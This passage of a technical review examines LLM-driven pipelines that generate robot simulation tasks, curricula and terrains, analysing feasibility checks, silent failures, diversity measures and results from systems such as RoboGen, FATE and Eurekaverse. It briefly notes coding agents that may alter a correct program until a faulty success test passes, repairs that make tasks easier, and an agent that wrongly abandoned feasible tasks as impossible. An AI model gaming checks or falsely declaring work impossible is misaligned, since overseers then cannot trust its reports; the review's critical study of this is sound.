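| Objects don't fit together closely enough | 2 | The staples don't fit the stapler |
| The reward is wrong or does not run | 6 | The reward for folding a chair encourages unfolding it |

Two of the faulty tasks, opening the window and unfolding a chair, are also among the 50 tasks in the skill-learning test, where the window task has a 100% success rate. Wang and colleagues say the test assumes correct rewards and subtasks, so they may have fixed the two tasks before running it.

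Longer tasks were faulty far more often. Of the 41 tasks with four or more subtasks, 13 were faulty (32%), compared with 5 of the 113 shorter ones (4%). The remaining faulty task involved a clock, and its number of subtasks isn't listed. If every subtask carried the same risk, the rate for short tasks would predict faults in only about 11% of the long ones. The difference probably arises because long tasks depend on more features of the objects. Making coffee, for example, requires removing a lid, but the lid on the 3D model doesn't come off.

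Training errors also accumulate across the steps of a task. The soup task requires the arm to open the microwave, which worked in 25% of runs. If moving the bowl and turning the knob each work at the average rate of 74.5%, all three steps succeed in about one run in seven.

Errors in different parts of a pipeline can also be related. A language model that swaps a chair's folded and unfolded positions may do so in the starting scene, the reward and the success test. The three would then be consistent, and the pipeline could report success for a robot that did the opposite of its task.

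### Pipelines run by coding agents

Wang and colleagues suggested returning error messages to the language model and using a vision-language model to check joint positions, but left both for later work. Several pipelines from 2026 include this kind of feedback by using coding agents.

*DemoFoundry* (2026) describes an agent based on GPT-6 Astra that starts from a picture of a scene. The agent rebuilds the relevant objects in simulation, adds the robot, and writes a program for the task. It then runs the program, checks whether the robot completed the task, and corrects the code. Because the program looks up each object's current position, it can produce demonstrations for many arrangements of the objects.

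*Any2Act* (2026) uses GPT-6 Astra in a similar way but calls it only twice, once to recognize the scene in a camera image and once to plan the movements. The simulator calculates exact heights and contacts, and a motion planner computes the paths. Each movement has its own success checks. For example, the robot closes the lid of a case only after a check confirms that the object is fully inside. A check like this could have stopped a RoboGen run in which the microwave door stayed shut.

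These two systems automate code repair and the reconstruction of a particular scene, which RoboGen did not do. But a person supplies the instruction, which RoboGen generated itself, and planning or program code replaces training, so the agent no longer has to choose a learning method or write a dense reward.

Other systems concentrate on the scene. In a newer version of V-CAGE, Liu and colleagues use an agent to run the whole pipeline, including the arrangement of objects. The system scatters the objects at random and takes a picture from above. An image-editing model redraws the picture with a sensible arrangement, other vision models work out where each object has moved, and an optimizer removes any collisions. Compared with random placement, this method raised the number of tasks that succeeded at least once from 24 to 35 of 43 possible tasks for an office desk, and from none to six of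 nine for a cabinet. Like the earlier version, the system also checks images after each step.

*SimWorld Studio* (2026) has a coding agent that generates scenes and navigation tasks. It uses a map of walkable areas to pick destinations the robot can reach. Making sure a task is possible is easier for navigation than for manipulation, where a reachable drawer may still be impossible to open. *BWM-Forge* (2026) describes another system, Code2Worlds-2, which turns generated 3D scenes into working simulations and tests them for collisions, contact, stability and task success.

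Some pipelines divide the work among several agents. In *ChronoAgentic* (2026), which builds physics simulations in general, separate agents plan, write and review the code. They have separate conversations and communicate only through files, so the reviewer is less likely to adopt the programmer's reasoning. But all three use Claude Opus 5, so the reviewer and programmer may still make the same mistakes. A fourth agent watches the resulting video and describes what it shows without judging it.

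Feedback could greatly reduce how many errors accumulate. An agent that finds and repairs four out of five errors at each stage would raise a stage's accuracy from 90% to 98%, and the share of sound tasks after five stages from 59% to 90%. But a trial run reveals only errors that make the program crash or fail its success test. If the test is wrong, the agent may change a correct program until it passes.

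It is unclear how much of the surrounding structure coding agents will still need. *X2Real* (2026) argues that language models often produce invalid settings and errors when they work directly with a simulator, and offers a simpler layer for agents to use. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a pipeline for industrial tasks, guides its agents with fixed formats, staged checks and other models as critics. Its developers expect some of these parts may become unnecessary as agents improve, and say the value of each new version of the pipeline has to be demonstrated again.

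## Checking that generated tasks are feasible, varied and new

A pipeline can produce hundreds of tasks even if many of them are impossible, mislabelled or copies of one another. A collection therefore needs four separate checks, because a task can pass one and fail another.

| Question | Usual measure | A drawer task that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code run? | Share of programs that run without errors | The program loads a cabinet that doesn't exist |
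| Can the robot solve the task? | Success of a script, planner or trained policy, or physical checks | The drawer is out of the arm's reach |
| Does the success test match the instruction? | A person or vision-language model compares the result with the instruction | The instruction is to open the drawer, but a shut drawer passes |
| Does the task add anything to the collection? | Difference from the tasks already in it | An earlier task opens the same drawer under another name |

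A trial run answers the first question, and GenSim's first two pass rates measure it. The other three are harder to answer automatically.

### Whether a task can be solved

The best evidence that a task is possible is a successful attempt, whether by a script, a planner or a trained policy. Repeated failure is much weaker evidence that the task is impossible. For example, RoboGen runs its learning method eight times on each subtask. If the method works in 10% of runs, all eight will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

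The solver may also be too weak for the task. In the January 2026 version of V-CAGE, Liu and colleagues had Pangu-7B, a small language model, write motion programs for 27 existing benchmark tasks. The original model solved none of them. After further training on about 900 examples, its average success rates ranged from 3% to 100% across the 27 tasks.

Language models can also be wrong when they declare a task impossible. *Skeptic* (2026), which studies how agents diagnose failures while learning robot skills, lists 11 tasks that an agent gave up on because it concluded that a necessary step was impossible. All of them later reached at least 90% success in some run, and a second run of the same procedure solved six. The agent based some of its conclusions on measurements of the wrong object, and others on a related task, with no failed attempt at the task itself. The list includes only claims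 that later runs disproved, so it doesn't show how often such claims are wrong.

A pipeline that discards every task its solver fails can lose many good ones. In *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026), an agent completed about 38% of the generated tasks it attempted. Another 38% failed because of the agent's planning, grasping or tracking, and 12% because of the interface. The task's design caused the other 12% to fail, which is only about a fifth of all failures.

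Whether a task counts as possible can depend on where its objects are placed. In the April 2026 version of V-CAGE, Liu and colleagues found that replacing random layouts with planned ones raised the number of tasks that succeeded at least once from 53 to 79 out of 105.

A trained policy's success rate is a stricter test, because it shows whether a robot can learn the task from the available data. In the GenSim experiments, Wang and colleagues trained policies on 200 demonstrations per task. The policies averaged 75.8% on a sample of generated tasks and 76.6% on human-written ones, so the generated tasks were about as learnable. But a low score can mean that a task is hard to learn, even when it is possible. A policy for pushing piles of small objects along a line reached only 27.7%, although the scripted robot had supplied demonstrations of it.

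### Physical checks and repairs

Some impossible tasks can be caught before a robot attempts them. *RoboGene* (2026) prompts a language model to look for mismatches between task and robot, such as a one-armed robot having to unscrew a bottle cap with nothing to hold the bottle.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FATE*, combine such checks with test runs and repairs. They define the feasibility of a task τ as

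μ(τ) = the probability that a policy drawn from ρ succeeds at τ in at least a share 1 − ε of attempts,

where ρ describes the policies from which the learner starts and ε is a small tolerance. A task is feasible if μ(τ) exceeds a minimum. This makes feasibility depend on the learner as well as the task, which fits the evidence above. Taken literally, however, the definition is too strict. A neural network with random settings almost never opens a drawer, so nearly every task that needs training would count as infeasible. Wei and colleagues say that μ is impractical to compute exactly, and they use two practical checks instead.

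The first check tests whether the robot can reach the objects in the scene, the objects can do what the task requires, their arrangement is physically plausible, and the robot's body suits the task. The second check runs the task with a motion planner and reinforcement learning. When either check fails, a vision-language model changes the scene, the instruction or the solver's settings, and the system tries again.

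| Version | Valid scenes | Valid scenes in which the task could be carried out | Feasible tasks overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 41.5% | 30.4% | 12.6% |
| Scene checks and repairs | 93.8% | 69.7% | 65.4% |
| Scene and execution checks, with repairs | 97.5% | 94.5% | 92.1% |

The last column is the product of the other two. When only the scene had been checked, about 30% of tasks with valid scenes still failed, so a sensible scene isn't enough. For opening a sliding window, the success rate was 20.6% with scene checks alone and about 88% with the full system.

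These results probably overstate how many of the original ideas were sound, because a repair can make the task easier. In a task about heating food, the system replaced an egg with a ready meal and later resized an object that collided with its surroundings. Wei and colleagues' formal goal limits how far a repair may change a task, but their main results don't measure the change. The system also repairs each task until its solvers succeed, and the evaluation uses the same kinds of solver.

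When the system checked tasks that people had labelled, 15% of the problems it reported during execution were false alarms, and it missed 19% of the real ones. Wei and colleagues explain that it is hard to tell a physically impossible task from an unstable learning algorithm.

### Silent failures

In a silent failure, the code runs without an error but the robot doesn't achieve the goal. For example, the gripper closes just beside a drawer handle, moves back as planned and leaves the drawer shut. If the pipeline only checks for crashes, it stores this attempt as a successful demonstration. Such errors can occur without any training, unlike exploits of a success test that a policy learns.

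A success test in the code can catch the shut drawer, unless the test itself is wrong. GenSim's third pass rate has this weakness, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three rates detects mismatches between the instruction and the robot's behaviour. In one of their tasks, the instruction is to put each coloured cylinder on the matching stand, but the code has the robot stack as many cylinders as possible on the same block.

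V-CAGE has Gemini 3 check an image after each subtask to catch silent failures. If a task has four subtasks and each fails silently 10% of the time, about 66% of the stored attempts are correct without a check (0.9⁴). If the check catches nine out of ten failures and never rejects a good step, the share rises to about 96%.

In the January paper, Liu and colleagues tested whether cleaner data leads to better policies. They trained policies for 35 tasks on data from V-CAGE and from a simpler version that counted every attempt that didn't crash as a success. The average success rate was 64.58% with V-CAGE and 46.86% with the simpler version. They credit the visual check for the difference, but the simpler version also lacked V-CAGE's method of placing objects without collisions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the visual check contributed. The simpler version's standard for success was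 also lower than GenSim's, which requires the scripted robot to complete the goals in the code.

The April paper tests the visual check separately on five long tasks.

| Task | Correct attempts without the check | Correct attempts among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh, scan and check out a product | 63.64% | 100% |
| Pack bread into a box | 81.82% | 100% |
| Pack pens and an eraser | 100% | 100% |
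| Put two objects in separate drawers | 72.72% | 100% |
| Pick up blocks | 45.45% | 100% |

This is stronger evidence that silent failures are common and that Gemini 3 can detect them. But every percentage in the middle column is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that each batch contained only 11 attempts. In that case, 40 of the 55 attempts were correct. Even if Gemini 3 approved all 40 and nothing else, the true error rate among approved attempts could be as high as about 7%. Liu and colleagues don't report how many correct attempts Gemini 3 rejected. A very strict judge could achieve 100% in the last column by approving only the clearest cases, but it would discard much of the data.

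A single image also can't show how the robot reached the final state. In *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave vision-language models eight frames from each attempt and averaged several scores. In one example, a robot had to move a stick into a green bin but left it lying on top. The scene looked right and scored 4.00 out of 5, but task completion scored 2.40 out of 10.

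Chen and colleagues conclude that their scores agree closely with human judgement, but they compared the two on just ten tasks. Only GPT-4V's completion scores matched people's reasonably well, while those from two smaller models, LLaVA 1.6 and Cambrian, did not. They measure agreement by dividing the correlation with human scores by the average error, and the result is hard to interpret. A judge with a correlation of 0.9 and an average error of 2 points gets 0.45, while one with a correlation of 0.3 and an average error of 0.5 gets 0.6, although it is much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones.

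### Measuring variety in words and pictures

The simplest measures of diversity compare task descriptions. Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's words and short phrases also appear in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each description against all the others and averages the results, so a lower value means more varied wording. It usually counts phrases of up to four words. If it counts only single words and pairs, the score for two descriptions of equal length is √(p₁p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of words and word pairs they have in common.

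Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording, so it can score opposite movements as similar and two descriptions of the same movement as completely different. "Open the top drawer" and "close the top drawer" share three of four words and two of three pairs of adjacent words, so their score is √(3/4 × 2/3) = 0.71. "Open the top drawer" and "pull out its upper compartment" share no words, so their score is 0.

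Embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning. A neural network turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and descriptions with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If three tasks have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), their pairwise similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, which average 0.47. Three copies of one task would average 1. The same calculation works for pictures of the scenes.

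In the RoboGen paper, Wang and colleagues used these measures to compare 106 generated tasks with GenSim and four human-made benchmarks. Lower values mean more variety.

| Measure | RoboGen | Behavior-100 | RLBench | Meta-World | ManiSkill2 | GenSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 106 | 100 | 106 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.284 | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.322 | 0.674 | 0.378 |
| Similarity of descriptions | 0.165 | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.263 | 0.194 | 0.288 |
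| Similarity of scenes (ViT) | 0.193 | 0.389 | 0.375 | 0.517 | 0.332 | 0.717 |
| Similarity of scenes (CLIP) | 0.762 | 0.833 | 0.864 | 0.867 | 0.828 | 0.932 |

RoboGen has the best value in every row. Its lead over Behavior-100 in Self-BLEU is small, and the largest differences are in the rows that compare pictures. But RoboGen adds objects that a task doesn't need, such as a lamp and a book in a task of putting a toy into storage. These make the scenes look more varied without requiring any new skill. GenSim's tasks all take place on one tabletop with a small set of objects, so their pictures look alike even when the tasks differ.

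The choice of language model can also change the ranking. Chen and colleagues measured the diversity of N descriptions with embeddings e₁ to e_N as

D = −(1/N) Σᵢ log[(1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ eᵢ·eⱼ],

where a higher value means more variety. In the three-task example, each task's average similarity to the other two is 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so D = 0.83. They applied this measure to GenSim, RoboGen and a third task generator, BBSEA, using four language models.

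| Model that produced the embeddings | GenSim | RoboGen | BBSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| Mpnet-base-v2 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

GenSim is the least diverse of the three when measured with MiniLM and the most diverse when measured with Llama 3.2. Chen and colleagues conclude that text is not a reliable measure of task diversity. Small differences between collections, such as RoboGen's lead over Behavior-100, are therefore weak evidence that one is more diverse than the other.

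### Comparing movements instead of words

Different words can also describe the same physical skill. RoboGen's published list includes opening a laptop lid, a box lid, a kettle lid and a dispenser lid. Each task has two subtasks, one for motion planning and one for reinforcement learning, and the movements are probably similar. In GenSim, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 used "rearrange", "sort", "insert" and "place" almost interchangeably for picking up an object and putting it down. Three of the generated tasks had different names and partly different code, but all consisted of putting coloured objects into coloured bowls.

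GenSim can also compare tasks using embeddings of their code. This comparison separated the tasks into six groups, including one mostly about rope and another mostly about building structures. The code contains a task's objects and goals, so it should give more information about the task than a one-line description, but duplicate tasks written with different code can still look new.

Chen and colleagues measured variety in the robot's movements. They used recorded attempts at a group of tasks to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe after an action. If the attempts are all alike, the model should predict them well after training on only a few. If they vary, its error should start high and fall as it trains on more.

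For GenSim's placement tasks, the error fell from 245.0 with 10 training episodes to 29.5 with 40, a factor of about 8. For RoboGen's tabletop tasks, it fell from 16.2 to 6.4, a factor of only 2.5, because every attempt at a task starts from the same state and the movements therefore hardly vary, even though the descriptions do. In contrast, many of BBSEA's drawer tasks had nearly identical descriptions, but the error fell from 402.4 to 69.6, a factor of almost 6.

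The factor is more informative than the error itself, because the systems use different robots and scenes, which can change the scale of the error. But the evaluation used all 40 episodes, so the last model was tested on the data it had learned from. Unpredictable physics can also be mistaken for variety, because a box that tumbles differently each time is hard to predict even though it doesn't teach the robot many skills.

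Another approach is to count the skills that the tasks require. *RoboWits* (2026), a benchmark of creative problem solving for robots, reports 32 basic movements, such as lifting, pouring and scooping, and 14 spatial relations between objects. Such counts are easy to understand, but they don't show how evenly the tasks are spread across the skills. A collection of 100 tasks could include 97 about placing objects and one each about pouring, pushing and scooping. It would cover four movements, the same number as a collection with 25 tasks for each.

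One way to correct for this is to use the effective number of movements, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of tasks that use movement i. It is 4 for the even collection and about 1.2 for the uneven one. A further check would be to record which parts of the robot and objects touch, and in what order. This could group the laptop lid with the box lid without relying on anyone's choice of words.

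### Novelty and its trade-off with feasibility

Diversity describes a whole collection, while novelty describes how much one new task differs from what the collection already has. A common measure is the average distance from the new task x to its k nearest neighbours in the archive of earlier tasks:

novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, aᵢ), over the k nearest tasks aᵢ.

The distance d can be 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. Suppose the archive contains several drawer tasks and k is 2. "Open the drawer slowly" might be 0.1 and 0.2 from its two nearest neighbours, which average to a novelty of 0.15. "Turn the key in the drawer's lock" might score 0.35. "Balance the cabinet on a spoon" might score 0.75, even though the arm cannot do it and the task is useless for training.

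A distance measure therefore favours odd tasks, and a generator that aims only for novelty will tend to produce them. Checking feasibility first can filter these out, but if the check depends on whether a solver succeeds, it also removes new tasks that the solver can't yet handle. GenSim shows this effect on a small scale, because Wang and colleagues left out tasks they considered too complicated, such as stacking boxes on pallets and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, to improve success rates. Some systems also have a language model judge whether a new task is interesting. This can reject odd tasks, but the result depends on which tasks that model tends to rate as interesting.

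### What people found when they checked

Human audits are still the most direct test of whether a generated task is possible and matches its instruction. Three such audits report their sample sizes.

| Collection | Sample | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim | 30 tasks, three reviewers | Mainly whether the robot's movements matched the instruction | More than half accepted on average |
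| RoboGen | 155 tasks | Whether the scene, subtasks and rewards were sound | 12% faulty |
| RoboWits | 60 tasks, three annotators | Whether a person could solve the task, and whether the generated solution would work | All solved, but 8% had an unworkable solution |

The results aren't directly comparable because each team asked a different question.

*RoboWits* most clearly separates whether a task is feasible from whether its intended solution works. Annotators controlled the simulated robot remotely, with two minutes per attempt, and solved all 60 randomly chosen tasks, but the generator's intended solution was infeasible in five of them. A pipeline that tested only its own solution would have rejected those five feasible tasks. Because the sample was small, up to about 5% of all the tasks could still be impossible. A person's success also doesn't guarantee that a policy can learn the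 task.

Audits of published task collections may miss faults that the developers have already removed. Chen and colleagues ran the released code of GenSim, RoboGen and BBSEA to generate new tasks and compared them with the published ones. Some scores were lower for the new tasks, which they attribute to filtering before publication. Other scores were higher, including completion scores for RoboGen and BBSEA, probably because the language models had improved since the original tasks were made.

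## Generating the next environment as the robot improves

A task can be feasible, correctly described and new, and still teach a robot nothing at its current stage. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, a sparse reward is the same each time, so the learning algorithm cannot tell which actions helped. For a robot that succeeds with probability p, the chance that ten attempts include at least one success and one failure is

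1 − p¹⁰ − (1 − p)¹⁰.

If a robot succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that ten independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 99.8% at p = 0.5 but only 9.6% at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. A dense reward gives some guidance even when the robot fails, but on a task that is far too hard it may only produce a cautious policy, such as one that walks to the edge of a gap and stops.

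A curriculum is meant to keep tasks between these extremes. For the drawer, training could start with the gripper already around the handle and then move the starting position farther away. A fixed curriculum follows a sequence chosen in advance, like the two stages people designed for Eureka's pen spinning. An adaptive curriculum moves the starting position farther away only when the arm succeeds often enough, and can move it closer again if the arm starts to fail.

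The adaptive rule can be simple. In *Assessing Evolutionary Terrain Generation Methods for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Howard, Kannemeyer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated two-legged robot on one rough terrain until it reached 90% of the maximum score or used 100 evaluations, then moved it to the next harder terrain. But a curriculum can only contain terrain that its generator can produce. When the researchers compared five generators on a grid of two measures of unevenness, a small neural network that turns coordinates into heights filled about 23% of the grid, and none of the other four filled more than 4%. A language model that writes terrain as code has a much larger space of possible terrains to draw on.

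### Eurekaverse: rewriting obstacle courses

*Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to teach a four-legged robot parkour. The system, Eurekaverse, has GPT-4o write obstacle courses and revise them as the robot improves, while the reward stays the same.

Each course is a Python function that sets the ground height every 5 cm across a strip 12 metres by 4 and places eight goals for the robot to reach in order. The function takes a difficulty between 0 and 1. In the human-written example in the prompt, the robot has to cross six platforms above a pit one metre deep. The gaps between the platforms are 0.1 + 0.7 × difficulty metres wide, so they range from 10 cm to 80 cm, which is more than the robot's length of 64.5 cm.

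One search has five rounds of the following steps:

1. GPT-4o writes 80 courses. A program rejects any that crash, rise above 3 metres or have height differences of more than 80 cm between goals. It also repairs small faults, such as a goal outside the course.
2. Eight policies train in parallel, each on ten of the courses.
3. Every policy attempts all the courses generated so far, including those that other policies trained on. The policy that does best overall wins.
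4. GPT-4o revises the winner's ten courses, eight times each, which gives 80 courses for the next round. The new policies continue from the winner.

Testing on all the courses favours a policy that has learned general skills over one that has mastered only its own ten. The ranking is sometimes wrong, so each new policy has a 75% chance of continuing from the top-ranked policy and a 25% chance of continuing from the second-ranked.

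For each revision, GPT-4o receives the old code, the number of goals the policy reached, the values of the reward terms, how often the robot's feet came too close to an edge, and descriptions of earlier courses. It is prompted to write a harder course if the policy reached more than 80% of the goals, an easier one if it reached less than 20%, and otherwise one of equal difficulty with different obstacles.

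GPT-4o determines which kinds of obstacle the robot meets, but a second curriculum controls how fast each kind gets harder within a training run. This curriculum follows a fixed rule and doesn't use a language model. A simulated robot that reaches 80% of the goals moves up one level on a ten-level difficulty scale, and one that reaches fewer than 40% moves down.

### Results against the human-designed courses

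Liang and colleagues mainly compared Eurekaverse with training on the human-designed courses from Extreme Parkour, an earlier system whose simulation set-up they reused. They tested the policies on a separate benchmark of 20 obstacle types, each at ten difficulties. On average, Eurekaverse's final policy reached nearly two more of the eight goals than the policy trained on the human-designed courses, and it performed nearly as well as a policy trained directly on the benchmark. The policy trained on the human-designed courses improved faster at first but then levelled off, perhaps because there were few distinct courses to learn from. Training on randomly placed ramps and boxes produced no improvement.

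The averages come from three runs of each method. Eurekaverse's final policy went through five rounds of 2,000 steps, but the search trained eight policies in every round, for a total of 80,000 steps. A search took about 24 hours on eight graphics cards and cost around $15 in language model fees. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out the time people spent designing the Extreme Parkour courses.

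Several reduced versions show that the sequence of courses matters:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the courses from the first round | Worse than the full system |
| Only the courses from the last round | Worse, since they suit a policy that already has the earlier skills |
| Varied courses, with no adaptation to the policy | Worse |
| Always harder courses, with no results from training | Similar at first, then performance declined |

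The last row is the most informative because that version also uses a language model and increases the difficulty, but it has no information about the robot. Without that information, the courses eventually stopped matching what the policy could do.

Liang and colleagues compared both policies on a real Go1 robot. They ran ten trials at each difficulty for box climbing, gap crossing and walking up a ramp, and ten trials in total on stairs. Eurekaverse's policy generally did better. It crossed gaps of up to 75 cm, climbed boxes more than 50 cm high and walked up a 30-degree ramp. The other policy often triggered the motors' power protection and damaged the robot on the ramp, so the researchers stopped its remaining ramp trials.

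The benchmark may favour generated courses because both consist largely of obstacles used in earlier work on robot parkour. GPT-4o was never given the benchmark, but a human-written example in the revision prompt shows sideways-facing ramps, which are one of the 20 benchmark obstacles.

### FCTS: building terrain from recorded failures

Eurekaverse gives GPT-4o the number of goals a policy reached, but not where it fell or what the ground looked like there. *FCTS* (Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds this information. The system runs a policy 512 times on each of a fixed set of validation terrains. It then finds the point where the policy most often stops, and records the location, the cause of the failure, the robot's orientation, a map of the surrounding 8 × 8 metres and simulator images.

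A language model uses this record to write three kinds of terrain. One reproduces the failure, one varies the local shapes but is equally hard for the robot, and one combines the two. Half of the next training run uses the new terrain, and the other half repeats terrain from earlier runs so that the policy doesn't lose old skills.

FCTS also searches over sequences of training runs. Like RF-Agent, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, but its tree holds trained policies instead of rewards, each below the one it continued from. It chooses a branch by the sum

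Q + c√N / (1 + n).

Q is the estimated best progress from the branch, N and n are the numbers of visits to the parent and to the branch, and c sets how heavily the search weights exploration. With c = 0.2 and N = 9, a branch with Q = 0.6 and five visits scores 0.7, while a branch with Q = 0.5 and one visit scores 0.8, so the search tries the second branch next.

The benefit of a new curriculum may appear only after further training. To estimate Q, FCTS therefore continues training each new policy along three temporary paths, each two training runs long, and measures how far the resulting policies get. Each addition to the tree takes seven training runs, six of them only for the estimate. Running them in parallel allowed about 25 additions in a 24-hour search instead of five.

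Parameswaran and colleagues tested the policies on simulated copies of two real sites, one covered in debris and one with exposed beams. They re-ran Eurekaverse with Claude Opus 4.8 in place of GPT-4o. In a modified version, the language model also received the references that FCTS used to write its validation terrains. The table shows the share of attempts that reached the end of the route. Each debris row covers two routes and each beam row one.

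| Site and difficulty | Extreme Parkour | Eurekaverse | Modified Eurekaverse | FCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris, easy | 29.8% | 29.4% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| Debris, medium | 23.9% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 85.8% |
| Debris, hard | 11.8% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 44.7% |
| Debris, very hard | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 11.4% |
| Beams, medium | 0.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 10.2% |
| Beams, hard | 10.9% | 19.1% | 23.8% | 27.7% |

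FCTS did much better than the other methods on the debris site, including on three further routes that the researchers specified directly. Results were mixed on the beam site, where ordinary Eurekaverse did best on one of the two routes.

The debris figures for FCTS probably overstate what a single policy from its curriculum can do. FCTS tests every policy in the tree on a copy of the target site and uses the one that performs best there, while the paper describes no such selection for the baselines. The site is not used to generate terrain or train policies. No experiment separates the effect of the failure records from that of the tree search or the repeated terrain, so the gain can only be attributed to the full method. On hardware, a Boston Dynamics Spot crossed one course with a pallet, a raised block and stairs, but the paper gives no success rate.

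The results also cover Eurekaverse on terrain less like standard parkour obstacles. Its success rate at the debris site, averaged over the four difficulty levels in the table, was 14.7%, slightly below the 16.5% of Extreme Parkour's human-designed curriculum, although it did better among the beams. A different team ran Eurekaverse for a different purpose, so this isn't a replication of the original experiment. But it suggests that Eurekaverse's advantage of nearly two goals on familiar obstacles may not carry over to irregular ground.

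### CurricuLLM: a sequence of subtasks

Eurekaverse and FCTS change the terrain but keep the task the same. *CurricuLLM* (Ryu, Liao and colleagues, 2024) does roughly the reverse, using a language model to divide a hard task into a sequence of easier ones and write a reward for each.

GPT-4 Turbo first describes at most five subtasks, using only quantities that the simulator provides. For a humanoid that has to run at any commanded speed up to 2 m/s, the plan started with standing stably and then walking at up to 1 m/s. For each subtask, the model writes up to five versions of the reward and, where the simulator allows it, the range of goals. A policy trains on each version, starting from the policy for the previous subtask. GPT-4 Turbo then reads statistics of the robot's movements and picks the policy that best fits the description. This avoids the need for the task metric that Eureka requires,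 but a misjudgement at one stage affects all the later ones.

The order of the subtasks is fixed before training begins. The model receives the earlier reward functions when it writes the next one, but it doesn't add an easier step if the robot gets stuck.

Ryu and colleagues found that their method's success rates on two object-moving tasks and a maze were similar to or better than those of standard learning methods and of a reward written in one pass. The lead was clearest in the maze, the hardest task. Success varied a lot between runs, which they attribute to the varying quality of the curricula.

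| Humanoid trained with | Error in following speed commands (m/s) | Falls or early failures |
|---|---|---|
| CurricuLLM | 0.46 ± 0.38 | 8.8% |
| One-pass reward | 1.13 ± 0.57 | 28.6% |
| Human-written reward | 0.41 ± 0.10 | 7.3% |
| Human-written reward plus a bonus for staying upright | 1.37 ± 0.66 | 0.5% |

The humanoid trained with the upright bonus stood still and ignored its commands, which is the same incentive problem as a robot hovering near a drawer handle. CurricuLLM roughly matched the better human-written reward on average, but its results varied much more. People still supplied some reward terms for safe movement and a rule for ending failed attempts. The resulting policy worked on the real humanoid at speeds of up to 1 m/s.

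None of these comparisons includes another curriculum. CurricuLLM can train up to 25 policies for one task and select among them at every stage, whereas the one-pass baseline trains on a single reward. The benefit could therefore come from the sequence of stages, the selection among policies, or both.

### OMNI: choosing tasks that are learnable and interesting

These systems all prepare a robot for a target that people chose. In open-ended learning, the aim is to keep acquiring skills with no final target, so the system needs another way to choose the next task.

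One candidate is learning progress, which measures how quickly the success rate on a task is changing. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, compute it from two running averages of the success rate, a fast one and a slow one:

learning progress = |p_fast − p_slow|,

after an adjustment that gives more weight to changes at low success rates. If the arm has recently improved at opening the drawer, the fast average might be 0.45 and the slow one 0.30, so progress is 0.15 before the adjustment. It falls to zero once the arm has mastered the task, and stays at zero if the task is impossible. It rises again if the arm starts to forget, because the formula ignores the direction of change.

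A robot can make progress forever on trivial variations, such as opening the drawer to 10 cm, then 11 cm, then 12 cm. OMNI therefore uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. It multiplies the chance of training on any task the model labels uninteresting by 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in two grid-like games, Crafter and BabyAI, and in a simulated kitchen, AI2-THOR. The kitchen has no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposes them and writes the tests of success. The table gives the number of tasks learned, where a task counts as learned if its success rate is at least 20% in the games or 60% in the kitchen.

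| Environment | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, learning progress alone accounts for 51 of the 78 additional tasks, and the language model accounts for the other 27. The model's judgements worked almost as well as a perfect filter the researchers built for comparison.

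The language model's task was easy, however. The researchers created the uninteresting tasks by repeating interesting ones with different numbers, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood. In further tests they used combinations and synonyms. Spotting such near-duplicates is simpler than judging which of two different skills will be more useful later.

The kitchen result has a different weakness. Each method is scored only on tasks it sampled itself, so it can do well by proposing easy ones. Both baselines sampled random tasks with up to ten steps, while one of GPT-4's proposals was only to find the coffee machine. The 13 to 2 lead shows that GPT-4 proposes tasks the agent can learn, but not that the agent became better at the same set of tasks.

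### OMNI-EPIC: writing the whole environment

*OMNI-EPIC* extends the idea from choosing tasks to programming them. It starts with three task descriptions and builds an archive of solved and failed tasks. A language model proposes the next task based on a group of similar tasks from the archive and their outcomes. A language model then writes code for the simulated world, the reward, the conditions for ending an attempt and a success test, with up to five rounds of repair if the code crashes.

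Before training, the language model compares the new task with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. Otherwise, a policy trains on it, starting from the policy for the most similar solved task. If the policy passes the success test, the task enters the archive as solved. If not, the language model modifies the environment and training starts again. If the policy still hasn't passed after a limited number of attempts, the task enters the archive as failed.

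In one run, a simulated R2D2 robot with six possible actions solved 16 tasks and failed six. It had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the model proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned that too. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the model left pushing out of later platform tasks.

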